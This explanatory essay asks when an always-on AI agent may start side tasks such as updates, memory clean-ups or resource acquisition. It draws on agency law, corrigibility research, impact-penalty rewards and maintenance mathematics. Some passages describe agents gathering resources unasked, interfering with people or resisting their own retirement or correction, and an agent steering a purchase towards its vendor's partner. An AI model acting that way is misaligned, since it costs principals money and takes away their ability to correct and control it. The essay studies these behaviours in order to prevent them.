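# When an autonomous agent may start tasks of its own while its principal might need it

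## Side tasks and the ways they make an agent unavailable

An autonomous agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out multi-step work without direction at each step. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Most of an agent's work responds to a *request*, which can be anything the principal asks of it, such as answering a question, drafting a letter or fixing a fault. But agents in 2026 also do work that nobody asked for at that moment, such as installing updates, tidying their stored notes and reading through the principal's mail for things that need attention. A *side task* is a task that an agent starts on its own initiative because the task helps with other goals.

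Side tasks are often useful. An assistant that gathers the sales figures before the manager asks for a report can answer sooner, and one that never updates falls further short of what it could be. But the principal may need the agent in the middle of a side task, at a time the agent could not have predicted. The agent may then be slow or busy, or it may behave differently from the day before.

A side task is one the agent chooses to do without a request from its principal. If the manager has ordered a report for every Monday at nine, the report and every step it needs are requested work, even if the manager is asleep when the agent begins. Reading last year's reports in case the manager wants a comparison is a side task. The distinction is less clear when a principal gives an instruction as broad as "keep our costs down", because almost any research could then pass for requested work.

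### Agents that work between conversations

An always-on agent has room for side tasks, unlike a chatbot that runs only when a user writes to it and does nothing between messages. *Building always-on agents* (2026), a developer guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains that the name is a little misleading. Such an agent spends most of its time asleep, using no tokens (the units of text that a model processes). When an event wakes it, the agent does one stretch of work, which Anthropic calls a run, then saves a record of what happened and goes back to sleep.

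Anthropic lists five components around the model. An event inbox collects messages and signals from other programs, and timers wake the agent at set times. Memory carries information from one run to the next. Permissions limit what the agent may do, and an outbox delivers its work to the user.

What happens to a request that arrives during a side task depends on how the agent receives events. Anthropic warns developers against letting every source of events call the agent directly, because two simultaneous events can start competing runs and a crash can lose an event. It recommends that each source write to a durable list, from which a background program called a worker takes events. Messages from the principal go on the same list. If there is only one worker and it handles one event at a time, a message that arrives during a side task is kept on the list, but the agent can't answer it until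 the run is over.

Anthropic attributes the return of these agents to lower prices and to better judgement in recent models, which are more reliable about what a user intends and when to check in. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, each solved task was 78% cheaper with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, while the saving on typical workloads was 40%. Anthropic sells the models, so its praise of their judgement calls for some caution. The price argument is easier to accept, because background work that was a waste of money a year ago may now pay for itself. Memory is another reason, since an agent that keeps notes for months collects stale and contradictory ones that need cleaning up.

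OpenAI launched dots, the best-known product of this type, on September 29, 2026. *Introducing dots* presents them as always-on agents "built to handle everything". The Japanese edition, *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes an agent with its own cloud computer that can work towards its user's goals 24 hours a day. According to OpenAI, a dot shows its real worth when it delivers finished work before the user has thought of asking.

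A dot without an assignment looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. According to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, the dot has read-only access to its owner's apps during this research, so it can look things up but can't change anything or write to anyone. Ortiz (2026), a journalist who had been sceptical about proactive agents, reports in *Dots opens up* that after setting one up on a phone, useful observations began to arrive without any further typing. That is one user's impression, but it shows how little the user has to do for side tasks to begin. Meta had released its own personal agent, Muse, three weeks before dots, and Riley reports that it too runs on a dedicated computer in the cloud.

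### Upkeep, preparation and acquisition

Sorting side tasks by purpose is useful because a task's purpose affects both its value and what can go wrong with it.

Upkeep, which includes updates, memory clean-up and the repair of broken connections, keeps the agent itself in working order. Digital Applied's *ChatGPT ‘Dreaming V3’ Memory* (2026), an article on a company blog, reports that in June OpenAI began to roll out a background process that writes and revises ChatGPT's memory of a user, replacing a list of saved memories. In OpenAI's own evaluation, factual recall reached 82.8%, up from 41.5% in 2024. This process runs automatically, so it involves little decision, but an agent that may choose when to rewrite its memory has to judge whether the time is suitable.

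Preparation is work ahead of a likely request, such as gathering data or writing a draft. Riley reports that one early tester of dots had forgotten to bill a publication, and that the agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives household examples from December 2026. A dot may notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the user approves. In both cases the agent reads and drafts unasked, but waits for approval before committing the user to anything. Preparation also relies on a guess about what the principal will want. If the tester had decided to write for that publication free of charge, the invoice would have been wasted work, whereas a sound memory clean-up helps with nearly any later request.

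Acquisition gives the agent more resources or access, such as computing power, storage, money, accounts or permissions. In the consumer products of late 2026, the user grants most of these. Ortiz reports that dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and that ChatGPT Plus subscribers in the United States are getting Wallet, a feature for purchases that the user approves. Such access would become acquisition if an agent sought it unasked, for example if a dot spent a quiet hour opening an account with a data supplier because a future report might need the data. Extra resources are useful for almost any goal, a point that alignment theorists discuss as instrumental convergence, and the agent keeps them after the task that justified them has ended.

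Some tasks belong to more than one kind. For example, updating an assistant to a version that requires access to every folder on the machine is both upkeep and acquisition.

### What the principal loses

The most obvious way a side task makes an agent unavailable is by keeping it busy. How much this matters depends on how the agent runs. A dot can work on several projects at once, so a background search need not block a question from its owner. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they can pause a dot at any time, and the activity view that Ortiz describes lets them monitor, stop or redirect background work. Those controls are more useful to someone looking at the screen than to someone who sends a message from a train and expects an answer. More rarely, a side task may set off the monitoring system Riley mentions, which can pause or stop a dot over a safety concern,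 leaving the agent unavailable for the next request.

An idle agent can also be unavailable because its side tasks have used up its usage allowance. According to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, from December 2026 subscribers to the Plus, Pro and Business plans have a single token allowance for ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. A user who reaches the limit can wait for the reset, move to a more expensive plan or buy credits. OpenAI expects that most users will not have to wait more often than before, and its quick "Instant" chat does not draw on the allowance. Still, any side task that does draw on it leaves less for the principal's requests until the reset, which may come long after the task is over.

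Early users of dots had little chance to notice side tasks using up their allowance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that the first release was limited partly because the feature is compute-intensive. Yet for the first month, using a dot did not count towards the allowance on eligible plans (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). At the end of October, OpenAI said it would continue to offer extended limits for dots (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*). The warm reception in those months is therefore little evidence of how people will feel when background research uses up tokens they wanted for something else. On a single office machine, side tasks and requests have to share limited processor time and working memory.

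A side task can also lock files. A lock stops other programs from writing to a file while one program is working on it. If an assistant reorganises a shared folder and holds a lock on the budget spreadsheet, the manager cannot save changes to it, and neither can a second run of the assistant. A lock can therefore obstruct a principal who has not asked the agent for anything. Read-only access, which OpenAI prescribes for proactive research, removes most of this danger, because a program that only reads seldom needs to lock files. However, it does not reduce token use or make a busy agent available.

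A side task can also change how the agent behaves, which is the hardest loss to notice. After an update or a rewrite of its memory, the agent may start on a request at once but handle it differently from last week. A command the manager relied on may have a new effect, or the rewritten memory may no longer include the manager's dislike of morning meetings. Updates are meant to change things, and most changes may well be improvements, but the manager did not see this one happen, and measuring response time would not reveal it. Unlike busyness, the loss of a preference does not end with the task and lasts until somebody notices it.

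### The office assistant

Suppose an office has an AI assistant that runs on one machine and has no backup. It has just finished a letter for its manager, and no other request is waiting. A software update is ready, but installing it takes 40 minutes, during which the assistant cannot answer anyone. The manager sends a request every two hours on average.

The case here has one principal, which makes it simpler than a real office. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, imagines a supplier's email that moves a renewal date forward. The office manager's dot flags it to the office manager, but the heads of operations and finance must act on it. (Reynar's company sells a product for this problem.) An agent that serves a whole team gets requests from several people, each with their own habits.

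The *request rate*, written λ, is the average number of requests per hour, which is one half in the example. The *idle gap* is the time between the end of one requested task and the arrival of the next request. The assistant is in an idle gap now and does not know how long it will last.

Requests are treated as random arrivals because the assistant can't predict when they will come. The manager writes for a reason, such as a client's call, the end of a meeting or a figure that looks wrong, but the assistant doesn't see these causes in advance. If requests come every two hours on average, two might still come ten minutes apart, followed by an empty afternoon. A random model accounts for this variation, which a fixed timetable would leave out.

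The usual starting point is a model that needs only the request rate and assumes that a request is equally likely to arrive in any minute, whatever happened before. This likelihood is called the *hazard*, the chance per unit of time that a request arrives now, given that none has arrived so far. With a constant hazard, a quiet hour is no sign that a request is due or that the manager has gone home. But people write in bursts and go to lunch, so their hazard rises and falls, and an assistant that knows the pattern can do better than one that knows only the average.

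An *uninterruptible stretch* is a part of a side task that must finish once it has started, as when an installer replaces program files and stopping halfway would leave the assistant unable to start. In the simplest version of the example, all 40 minutes of the update are one such stretch. If the manager writes during it, the *extra wait* is the part of the delay caused only by the side task. It excludes the time the assistant needs to do what the manager asked and any time spent on an earlier request. The *idle wait* is any time the assistant chooses to stay free after the letter before it starts installing anything.

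*Availability* is the share of time in which the assistant could start on a request at once. The term comes from reliability engineering, where some versions of the measure exclude planned maintenance. For the manager, maintenance has to count as downtime, because an assistant in the middle of an update can't respond any more than one that has crashed. Availability captures only part of the loss, since an assistant that has forgotten how the manager likes letters written still counts as fully available.

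The assistant's *mandate* is what the manager has authorised it to do, with limits on scope, time and resources. The manager might allow security updates at any hour and new features only after six in the evening, or might not mention updates at all. The *reserve* is the processor time, working memory, quota or money that the assistant keeps free for requests that may come.

Waiting to install the update until the manager has gone home will often be right. But some managers write at midnight, and some updates close a security hole that would stay open all afternoon. Until the update is installed, the old version also handles every request, with whatever faults the new one fixes. So once the letter is done and the inbox is empty, the assistant has to decide whether it may install the update on its own authority and, if so, whether to start now, wait or ask the manager first.

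## Deciding whether the task is allowed at all

The office assistant can always justify installing the update on the grounds that a newer version will be better at whatever the manager asks next. This reason is usually sound, but it applies just as well to sorting old notes, copying last year's reports, requesting more storage or opening an account with a data supplier, so the assistant can't use it to tell which of these tasks it may do.

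*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. An assistant that writes letters and one that books flights have different jobs, but both will fail if they are broken, out of date or short of memory. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that a sufficiently advanced system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it. His list also includes protecting one's goals from modification, protecting oneself from harm, and acquiring resources. Nick Bostrom developed the idea further in 2012.

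Some philosophers doubt that the pattern is so general. One argument is that an agent with random desires is no more likely than not to choose self-preservation or more resources. One reply is that the models behind this argument leave out the central case, in which an agent improves its position now to pursue its goals later. The dispute matters little for the office assistant because its purpose isn't random. It exists to handle requests that haven't come yet, and being in good order helps with nearly all of them.

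In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) accepts that an agent with limited capacity may benefit from building and maintaining resources, depending on what they help it achieve later and how much work they take. But he warns that groups of agents also spend effort organising themselves, which can produce goals nobody assigned, including keeping the group going. He would train agents to leave authority over such arrangements with their users.

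### Limiting instrumental goals or managing them

Alignment researchers usually treat instrumental goals as a hazard, because these goals can lead a system to resist shutdown or seek power. They therefore aim to find out when such goals emerge and then remove or block them. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, sees a tension in this approach, because researchers also expect any advanced system to have these goals.

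Fourie's alternative borrows from Aristotle. A bed gets its purpose from its maker, and that purpose makes certain features necessary, such as a stable and roughly level surface. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity: if there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams. Fourie applies the same reasoning to AI. If developers reward a system for planning far ahead and then deploy it where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary to its purpose even though nobody specified it. Because this isn't a malfunction, it can't be fixed like a software bug. Other instrumental behaviour arises by accident, when training, users and infrastructure interact in ways no designer foresaw. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as features of these systems, by shaping the systems' purposes, limits and surroundings.

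The argument fits the office assistant fairly well. If the manager wants an assistant that still works next year, somebody has to update it at some point. But this doesn't show that the assistant may start the update itself, since the manager or a technician could do that.

The usual view has a different weakness. An assistant with no tendency to look after itself would be easy to control, but it would soon be out of date unless somebody else did all its upkeep. In practice the two positions are closer than they sound. Fourie himself recommends limiting the actions open to a system where necessary and, in the short term, perhaps shortening the period over which it plans. An assistant that plans only as far as this evening has little reason to open an account with a data supplier or to sort its notes for next month. Fourie's argument is conceptual and includes no experiment, so it doesn't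 show how much acquisition a shorter horizon would prevent or how much useful upkeep would be lost.

For side tasks, it seems sensible to manage upkeep and to limit acquisition more firmly, because its results outlast the task. Either way, the agent needs tests that don't depend on whether the task is useful. It should ask whether the task serves the principal's purpose, falls within the agent's mandate, can be undone, and leaves the principal able to correct the agent. Asking in this order saves effort, since there is no point in planning how to undo a task that serves somebody else.

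### Whose purpose, and on whose authority

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, tests an agent's purpose through the *duty of loyalty*. Everything an agent does in that role must be for the principal's benefit, and the agent may not use the position for its own material gain. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. If the agent finds them for $9,000, it may not bill the principal $10,000 and keep the difference.

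A software agent can't keep money for itself, but the company that runs it can profit from the agent's choices. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and chooses the higher price because its company has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. Side tasks are especially prone to this problem because nobody asked for them or is waiting to inspect the result. An assistant could delay the office's work by spending an hour gathering data that mainly improves its vendor's product.

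The legal comparison is limited because software, unlike a human agent, doesn't agree to act under the principal's control and can't face financial or criminal penalties for misbehaving. The threat of liability therefore can't keep an assistant loyal, so its developers and the office have to rely on its design, its permissions and later checks.

A task can serve the manager's purpose and still be outside the mandate. The manager may want cheaper electricity without wanting the assistant to change supplier. But no instruction covers everything, so the law recognises *implied authority*, the authority to do what the agent reasonably understands as necessary to carry out the task. Riedl and Desai describe a principal who allows up to $100 to get a document delivered by ten the next morning. The agent may reasonably choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service that has had recent problems.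 If it spends $150 and this exceeds its authority, it owes the extra $50.

Implied authority is weaker for side tasks, because there is no assigned task to show what is necessary. The assistant's general role may still imply some permission. Hiring a caretaker implies permission to change a light bulb, and making an assistant responsible for correspondence may imply permission to repair its broken connection to the mail server. Opening an account in the office's name is much harder to defend on that basis.

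Authority over an agent can also be divided. Ferreira (2026), in the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, describes assistants that act under a standing mandate, which the principal can revoke at any time. He separates this mandate from ownership, meaning the power to keep the agent running or shut it down. A vendor may operate an agent whose mandate a customer holds. In that case, the vendor's ability to send new software to the assistant's machine doesn't give the assistant the manager's permission to be away for 40 minutes on a busy afternoon. Ferreira also points out that an agent can ask, keep watching or defer, as well as act or not act.

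Developers' written rules address part of this question. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should avoid high-stakes autonomous actions that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. An assistant whose manager has never mentioned updates can usefully ask whether the manager would prohibit them. The September 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec requires autonomous work to stay within an agreed scope and bars models from pursuing self-preservation, or the accumulation of computing power, data or credentials, as ends in themselves. That ban alone would not stop an agent from gathering resources as a means to another end, which is how instrumental convergence works, so the agreed scope has to prevent it.

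### Whether anyone can undo it

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose AI models whose overriding aim is to keep their principal able to guide, correct and control them. They illustrate the idea with short stories about an agent, which Harms elsewhere calls Cora. In one story, Cora notices an open refrigerator door. The principal can reopen the door if Cora is wrong to close it, but the food will spoil if Cora is wrong to leave it open. So Cora closes the door and tells the principal, in case there was a reason for leaving it open.

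Doing nothing can therefore be the irreversible choice. The manager can postpone an update or restore the old version, but can't take back files that an intruder copied through an unpatched security hole. Using resources is also irreversible. In another story, Cora uses more resources than it needs and could cut its consumption to 80% without significant drawbacks, or to 45% by becoming sluggish. It goes no lower than 80% because a responsive agent is more useful to the principal. It also checks whether the principal agrees with that balance.

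Reversibility is too crude to be the only test of whether a task is allowed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that making an omelette requires breaking eggs. Once an agent has to do something irreversible, a reward for reversibility gives it no reason to avoid further damage, such as setting the kitchen on fire.

One proposal is to reward the agent for staying able to do tasks that nobody has assigned yet. Each possible future task is a situation that the agent might have to bring about. If this would take n steps, the task counts for γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. A task that has become impossible counts for zero. The extra reward is the average of these values over all possible future tasks, multiplied by a weight for how much future tasks matter compared with the current one. A robot that breaks a vase loses the reward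 for every future task that needs the vase.

The formula distinguishes delay from permanent loss. Suppose γ is 0.99 and each step takes a minute. When the assistant's update has 40 minutes left, a request it could otherwise have met at once counts for 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, instead of 1. The value returns to 1 when the update ends. If the assistant deletes last year's reports to save space, the value of every request that needs them permanently falls to zero.

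The reward also gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt, moving towards a person who will eat it. Once the sushi is eaten, no future task can involve it, so the agent takes it off the belt. In their simplest mathematical example, one situation will change into another unless the agent prevents it. The agent prevents the change whenever the probability of a future task that needs the old situation is more than (1 − γ) times that of a task that needs the new one. With γ at 0.99, the first task need only be more than one hundredth as likely as the second. In an office, the same incentive could make an assistant stop the manager from deleting an old folder. It could even make the assistant resist its own retirement, since a retired assistant can't do any future tasks.

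The proposed fix compares the agent with an imaginary copy that has followed a default course, such as doing nothing. The agent gets credit for a future task only if both could complete it, and the slower of the two determines how much. If the person would have eaten the sushi under the default course, the copy can't do tasks involving it, so the agent gains nothing by taking it.

Krakovna and colleagues proved that the repair removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible result. They also tested it in small grid worlds. In the sushi world, the agent without a default for comparison interfered once per episode, and the repaired agent never did. When a neural network estimated the rewards, the repair reduced the average from 0.64 interferences per episode to 0.05. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, an agent rewarded for reversibility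 caused two side effects per episode, as many as an agent with no extra reward. An agent given the exact version of the future-task reward caused none, and one given the neural-network version caused 0.53 on average.

The repair also means that an agent earns nothing extra by becoming more capable than its idle copy, because the slower of the two determines the credit. The reward can count against a side task that causes delay or destroys something, but it can't give the agent a reason to gather resources. The update therefore has to be justified by its value to the manager.

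The comparison should also use a default set before the side task starts. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens a door to go to the shop. Wind will then knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. If the agent resets its default at every step, the broken vase becomes part of the default once the door is open, and the agent no longer has a reason to close the door. Likewise, an assistant halfway through a memory clean-up should compare the result with the memory it started from, not with the half-sorted one.

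But they leave the choice of default open, and the right default for an assistant isn't obvious. "Doing nothing" could mean staying idle all afternoon or keeping up the maintenance the manager is used to. They also treat all future situations as equally likely, although a manager is far more likely to ask for a letter than for most other things an office machine could produce.

### Availability for work and availability for correction

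Being unable to get a letter written for 40 minutes is a different problem for a manager than being unable to stop the assistant for 40 minutes. It can be reasonable for an agent to trade some of its availability for work for a later benefit. A slower answer today may be worth it for better answers all month, just as an office may send an employee on a course. Researchers who study *corrigibility*, the property of remaining open to correction, don't let an agent trade away its availability to be stopped or corrected.

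In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi restates five conditions for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. The agent must shut down when asked, not prevent people from pressing the shutdown button, and not try to get the button pressed. Any successors it builds must also respect shutdown. Otherwise, the agent must pursue its normal goal.

To meet these conditions, Nayebi gives the agent five separate scores instead of one overall measure of success. In order of weight, they cover deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Call the weights α₁ to α₅, and let B be the largest size the task score can have, positive or negative. When the agent waits for the human instead of disabling the switch and acting, its deference score rises from −1 to +1, a gain of 2α₁. One of the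 conditions in the proof is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

Doubling both sides gives 2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅. The left side is the gain from deferring, and the right side is the most the agent could gain on truthfulness, low impact and the task by not deferring, so no update can be useful enough to outweigh deference. Nayebi also proves that no agent maximising a single combined reward can meet all five conditions in every environment of a certain class. That class includes environments where the agent can tamper with its reward and where the reward doesn't penalise some catastrophes.

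The model is stricter than most offices would want, because the agent waits for a human reply before it acts, and nobody replies at three in the morning. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a related property, shutdown instructability, and show that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. As Nayebi explains their conditions, one of them is vigilance, which means the human switches the agent off whenever its action looks worse than stopping. But side tasks tend to run when the principal is busy or asleep, so an agent that is willing to stop may still waste a whole night because nobody told it to stop. Nayebi shows more generally that corrigibility doesn't guarantee a net benefit.

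If correction has strict priority, the manager may accept that the assistant can't answer during the 40-minute update, but only if some control outside the assistant can still stop it, for example by cutting its access to files and the network. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent with an emergency stop that works even when the agent isn't free to read a message. The stop withdraws permission for autonomous work, refuses any further submissions and prevents the agent from waking up again until someone deliberately releases the stop.

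### When the side task changes the agent

An update to the assistant itself needs separate treatment because the manager authorised the assistant as it was before the change. Permission to install security updates at any hour lets the old version start the installation, but it doesn't settle whether the new version should keep all the old one's permissions, especially if it behaves differently.

Instrumental convergence also gives an agent reason both to make itself more capable and to protect its goals from change. An assistant might therefore be too quick to install an update that makes it faster and too slow to install one that corrects its goals. Once the manager orders a correction, installing it is a requested task rather than a side task, and the assistant shouldn't use its current goals as a reason to put it off.

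Theory gives only limited assurance that an agent will remain corrigible after an update. Potham and Harms list preserving corrigibility through self-modification as an unsolved long-term problem. Nayebi extends the corrigibility guarantee to agents that create successors, with a bounded probability of failure, but he also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent that an attacker has altered arbitrarily will ever become uncorrigible. Checking behaviour over a limited period is more tractable. An ordinary patch from a known vendor is far less worrying than an arbitrary alteration, but the limited check is still worthwhile. After installation, a program outside the assistant can confirm that the stop control works and that the list of permissions hasn't grown, and restore the old version if either check fails.

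The same caution applies when an agent rewrites its own notes or instructions. GenericAgent, an agent system that turns past work into reusable procedures, keeps its basic tools fixed and lets only the procedures change. It may not modify its core source code during self-directed exploration. These limits remove the most dangerous kind of self-update, but a badly revised procedure can still change how the agent handles the next request.

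### Three rules for starting work unasked

The simplest rule is to act only on instruction. It protects the principal from unwanted projects and makes responsibility clear, but it would leave the assistant unpatched whenever the manager forgot to mention updates. The assistant would also have to interrupt the manager more often, to ask about every small repair. The rule still requires judgement, because an agent must work out what an instruction implies.

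At the other extreme, the agent could start any task it estimates to be worthwhile. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), on software development with AI agents, gives a formula that takes a plan's expected value and subtracts weighted terms for money and computing, expected losses from failure, and human attention. The organisation sets the weights, and the plan with the highest total is chosen. But the formula applies only to plans that already meet mandatory requirements for security, policy and service levels, so a plan must be allowed before its benefit is considered.

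An agent's own estimate is a poor basis for that permission. Because of instrumental convergence, almost every side task has some benefit the agent can count, and the agent may be mistaken about what the principal wants. A task can also have a positive expected value and still carry a serious risk. If a change to the office's filing system has a 70% chance of a gain of ten and a 30% chance of an irreversible loss of ten, its expected value is plus four. An agent that maximised expected value would make the change, while a corrigible one would wait for the manager to decide.

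Standing permission, in which the principal approves a class of tasks in advance, falls between these two. In the laboratory described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, a person approves each campaign of experiments once, including its aim, method, candidate samples and budget. The agent can then run approved samples, analyse the results and repeat failed measurements. It can't approve a campaign, exceed the budget, delete records or alter the log of its own actions. The person can withdraw permission at any time, and the withdrawal takes effect before the agent's next action that changes anything. Without permission to run a single injection directly, the agent can still prepare it by filling in the form for a human to submit.

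*KAPPA* (2026), a system in which language-model agents check the proofs in statistics papers, uses a stricter list. Nobody is present to grant permission during its long runs, so a file allows only the project's own scripts and blocks everything else, including network access and changes to the rules. Because such a list sometimes blocks useful work, the controlling program counts the refusals after each session and stops if the agents couldn't run commands they should have been able to run. This is a sensible way to fail because a person can then extend the list, whereas nobody would be alerted to the gaps if an agent filled them by its own judgement.

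GenericAgent gives its agent standing permission to work and lets it choose its own tasks. In one session that its developers describe, the agent began work after its user had been away for 30 minutes, with no further instruction. It could inspect the system, write reports, create tools and carry out reversible maintenance on the local machine, but it could not publish externally, make payments or make destructive changes to the system. Over 15 or more rounds, it found a stock-trading program occupying 939 network ports at 3 a.m., identified two known vulnerabilities in a software package and wrote three monitoring scripts. It also corrected an inconsistency in its own file names.

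These are reasonable limits for a night's work, and every activity the developers list falls within them. But the developers chose this case from more than 500 sessions to show the system's range, so it is weak evidence of how often such nights go well. The limits cover which kinds of action are allowed, but not what should happen if the user comes back partway through. When GenericAgent plans its own exploration, it scores possible tasks on whether they fill gaps in its skills, whether they improve skills it often uses, their practical value and their novelty. None of these four criteria measures a task's downsides for the user, and the language model itself estimates the last two.

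Standing permission suits side tasks best, provided that the agent uses its own estimate only to choose among tasks the principal has already allowed. The permission can also start narrow and grow. In one of Harms's stories, Cora's mandate says nothing about spare time, so Cora spends it on research and writing that might make its principal rich, without publishing or selling anything, and reports this at the next natural opportunity. The principal replies that, without explicit permission, Cora should keep to theoretical research on certain subjects and show the work to nobody else.

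The office manager could set similar rules for updates. The assistant may install security patches from its vendor without asking, as long as the old version can be restored and a separate stop control works throughout. It must ask before installing anything that adds permissions or changes how it handles requests, and it may not open accounts or spend money on its own initiative. These rules allow the assistant to install the waiting update if it is an ordinary security patch, but the manager has not said that this afternoon is a good time to do it.

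## Estimating what the task is worth and how long it can be put off

The manager's rules let the office assistant install a security patch without asking. But an allowed task may not be worth doing, and a worthwhile task may lose little value if it waits until evening. Upkeep is valuable mostly because it prevents failures, which the assistant can measure in hours of outage. Preparation saves work on a later request, so its value depends on whether that request comes.

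### The age-replacement rule

Maintenance engineers have a standard rule called age replacement for parts that wear out. The operator replaces a part when it fails or when it reaches a planned age T, whichever happens first. The same calculation works for an agent that gradually clogs up. Suppose the office assistant builds up temporary data as it works and eventually crashes. A planned clean-up takes it out of service for p hours. A crash takes it out for f hours, including the time it takes somebody to notice and restore it. After a clean-up or a restore, the assistant is as good as new.

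The survival function R(t) is the probability that the assistant runs for t hours after a clean-up without crashing. Each cycle of its life starts when the assistant comes back into service and ends when the next outage is over. The outage is a planned clean-up with probability R(T) and a crash with probability 1 − R(T), so the average outage per cycle is pR(T) + f(1 − R(T)).

The average running time per cycle, U, is the area under R from 0 to T:

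U = ∫₀ᵀ R(t) dt

Each moment of the cycle adds running time only if the assistant has survived until then, which is why the survival function appears here. Over many cycles, the share of time spent running approaches the average running time divided by the average length of a whole cycle. *Estimating Distributions with Failure Rate Properties from Noisy Quantile Data* (2026) credits this way of reasoning, known as renewal-reward theory, to Smith in 1955. The assistant's availability is therefore

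U / (U + pR(T) + f(1 − R(T))).

In this example, a clean-up takes half an hour and a crash loses five hours. The survival function comes from a Weibull distribution, a common model of lifetimes in which the risk rises with age if the shape parameter is above 1, stays constant if it is 1 and falls if it is below 1. With a shape of 2 and a scale of 100 hours, R(t) = exp(−(t/100)²). The chance of a crash in the next hour is then about 0.2% ten hours after a clean-up and about 1% after fifty.

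Without planned clean-ups, the assistant runs for 88.6 hours on average and is then down for five hours, so it is available 94.7% of the time. If it plans a clean-up after 34 hours, it reaches that point in 89% of cycles. In the average cycle, it then runs for 32.7 hours and is down for about one hour, which raises its availability to 97.1%.

| Planned clean-up after | Cycles that end in a crash | Availability |
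|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.2% | 90.7% |
| 10 hours | 1.0% | 94.8% |
| 20 hours | 3.9% | 96.7% |
| 34 hours | 10.9% | 97.1% |
| 50 hours | 22.1% | 96.9% |
| 100 hours | 63.2% | 95.7% |
| Never | 100% | 94.7% |

An assistant that cleans up every five hours almost never crashes, but it is available less than one that never cleans up. Near the best interval of 34 hours, the exact timing matters little. Cleaning up every 40 hours instead lowers availability by only 0.04 percentage points. If the 34 hours run out at two in the afternoon, the assistant can wait until the manager has gone home with almost no loss of availability.

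The best interval is the one at which

z(T)·U − (1 − R(T)) = p/(f − p),

where z(T) is the failure rate at age T, meaning the chance of a crash per hour for an assistant that has survived until then. In the example, the right side is 0.5/4.5, or 0.11. The left side starts at zero and grows with T as long as the failure rate grows, and it reaches 0.11 at about 34 hours. *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026) treats the same problem with costs in place of outages, and states that there is exactly one best interval if the failure rate rises without limit.

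These are long-run averages. *Component availability for an age replacement preventive maintenance policy* notes that earlier research assumed an infinite future, and instead calculates availability for a component with a finite economic life. If the office is going to replace its assistant next week, a clean-up today may not bring enough benefit before then to justify the work.

### When upkeep only costs time

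Planned clean-ups improve availability only if recovering from a crash takes longer than a clean-up and the risk of a crash grows with the time since the last clean-up. *Adaptive Age Replacement* (Fox, 1966), a memorandum for NASA, gives the same two conditions in terms of cost. If recovering from a crash takes no longer than a clean-up, the assistant may as well run until it crashes.

The condition on growing risk is easier to overlook. Suppose the failure rate is a constant z. The proportion of cycles that end in a crash, 1 − R(T), is then equal to zU. Dividing the average outage per cycle by the average running time gives

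fz + pR(T)/U.

The first term is the outage from crashes, which doesn't depend on how often the assistant cleans up. The second is the outage from the clean-ups themselves, so cleaning up only adds to the total outage. With the same average life of 88.6 hours but a constant failure rate, a clean-up every 34 hours lowers availability from 94.7% to 93.6%.

The assistant needs to know what kind of fault it is guarding against before it schedules regular upkeep. Leftover data and contradictory notes build up, so clearing them out removes a growing risk. But an outage at the company that hosts the underlying model is just as likely an hour after a restart as a week after it, so restarting every night to prevent outages would waste time.

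A new assistant won't know its own failure rate. Fox studied an operator who has to learn how fast parts wear out by watching them fail. If this operator must choose one replacement age now and keep to it, never replacing a part before it fails can be the best choice, even though every failure rate the operator considers possible rises with age. Fox suggested that this is because a part that has lasted a long time is probably one of the durable ones, so the operator's estimate of the risk can fall while the true risk rises. An operator who replaces a part early also doesn't learn how long it would have lasted. Fox thought it intuitively desirable to err towards longer intervals while learning, though he couldn't say exactly how much longer. He proved that, as experience accumulates, the intervals set by his adaptive policy converge on the one the operator would choose with full knowledge.

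Counting failures is simpler than estimating a survival function. Makabe and Morimura (1963), in *On Some Preventive Maintenance Policies*, proposed making a quick repair after each of the first few failures and a full overhaul after the k-th. For Weibull lifetimes with a shape β above 1, the number that gives the highest availability is

k = [(overhaul time / quick repair time − 1) / (β − 1)] + 1,

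with the part in square brackets rounded down. With a shape of 2 and an overhaul that takes five times as long as a quick repair, the operator should overhaul at the fifth failure. The scale of the distribution doesn't appear in the formula, so the operator needn't know how long the system usually lasts. If the failure rate falls with age, the best policy is never to overhaul.

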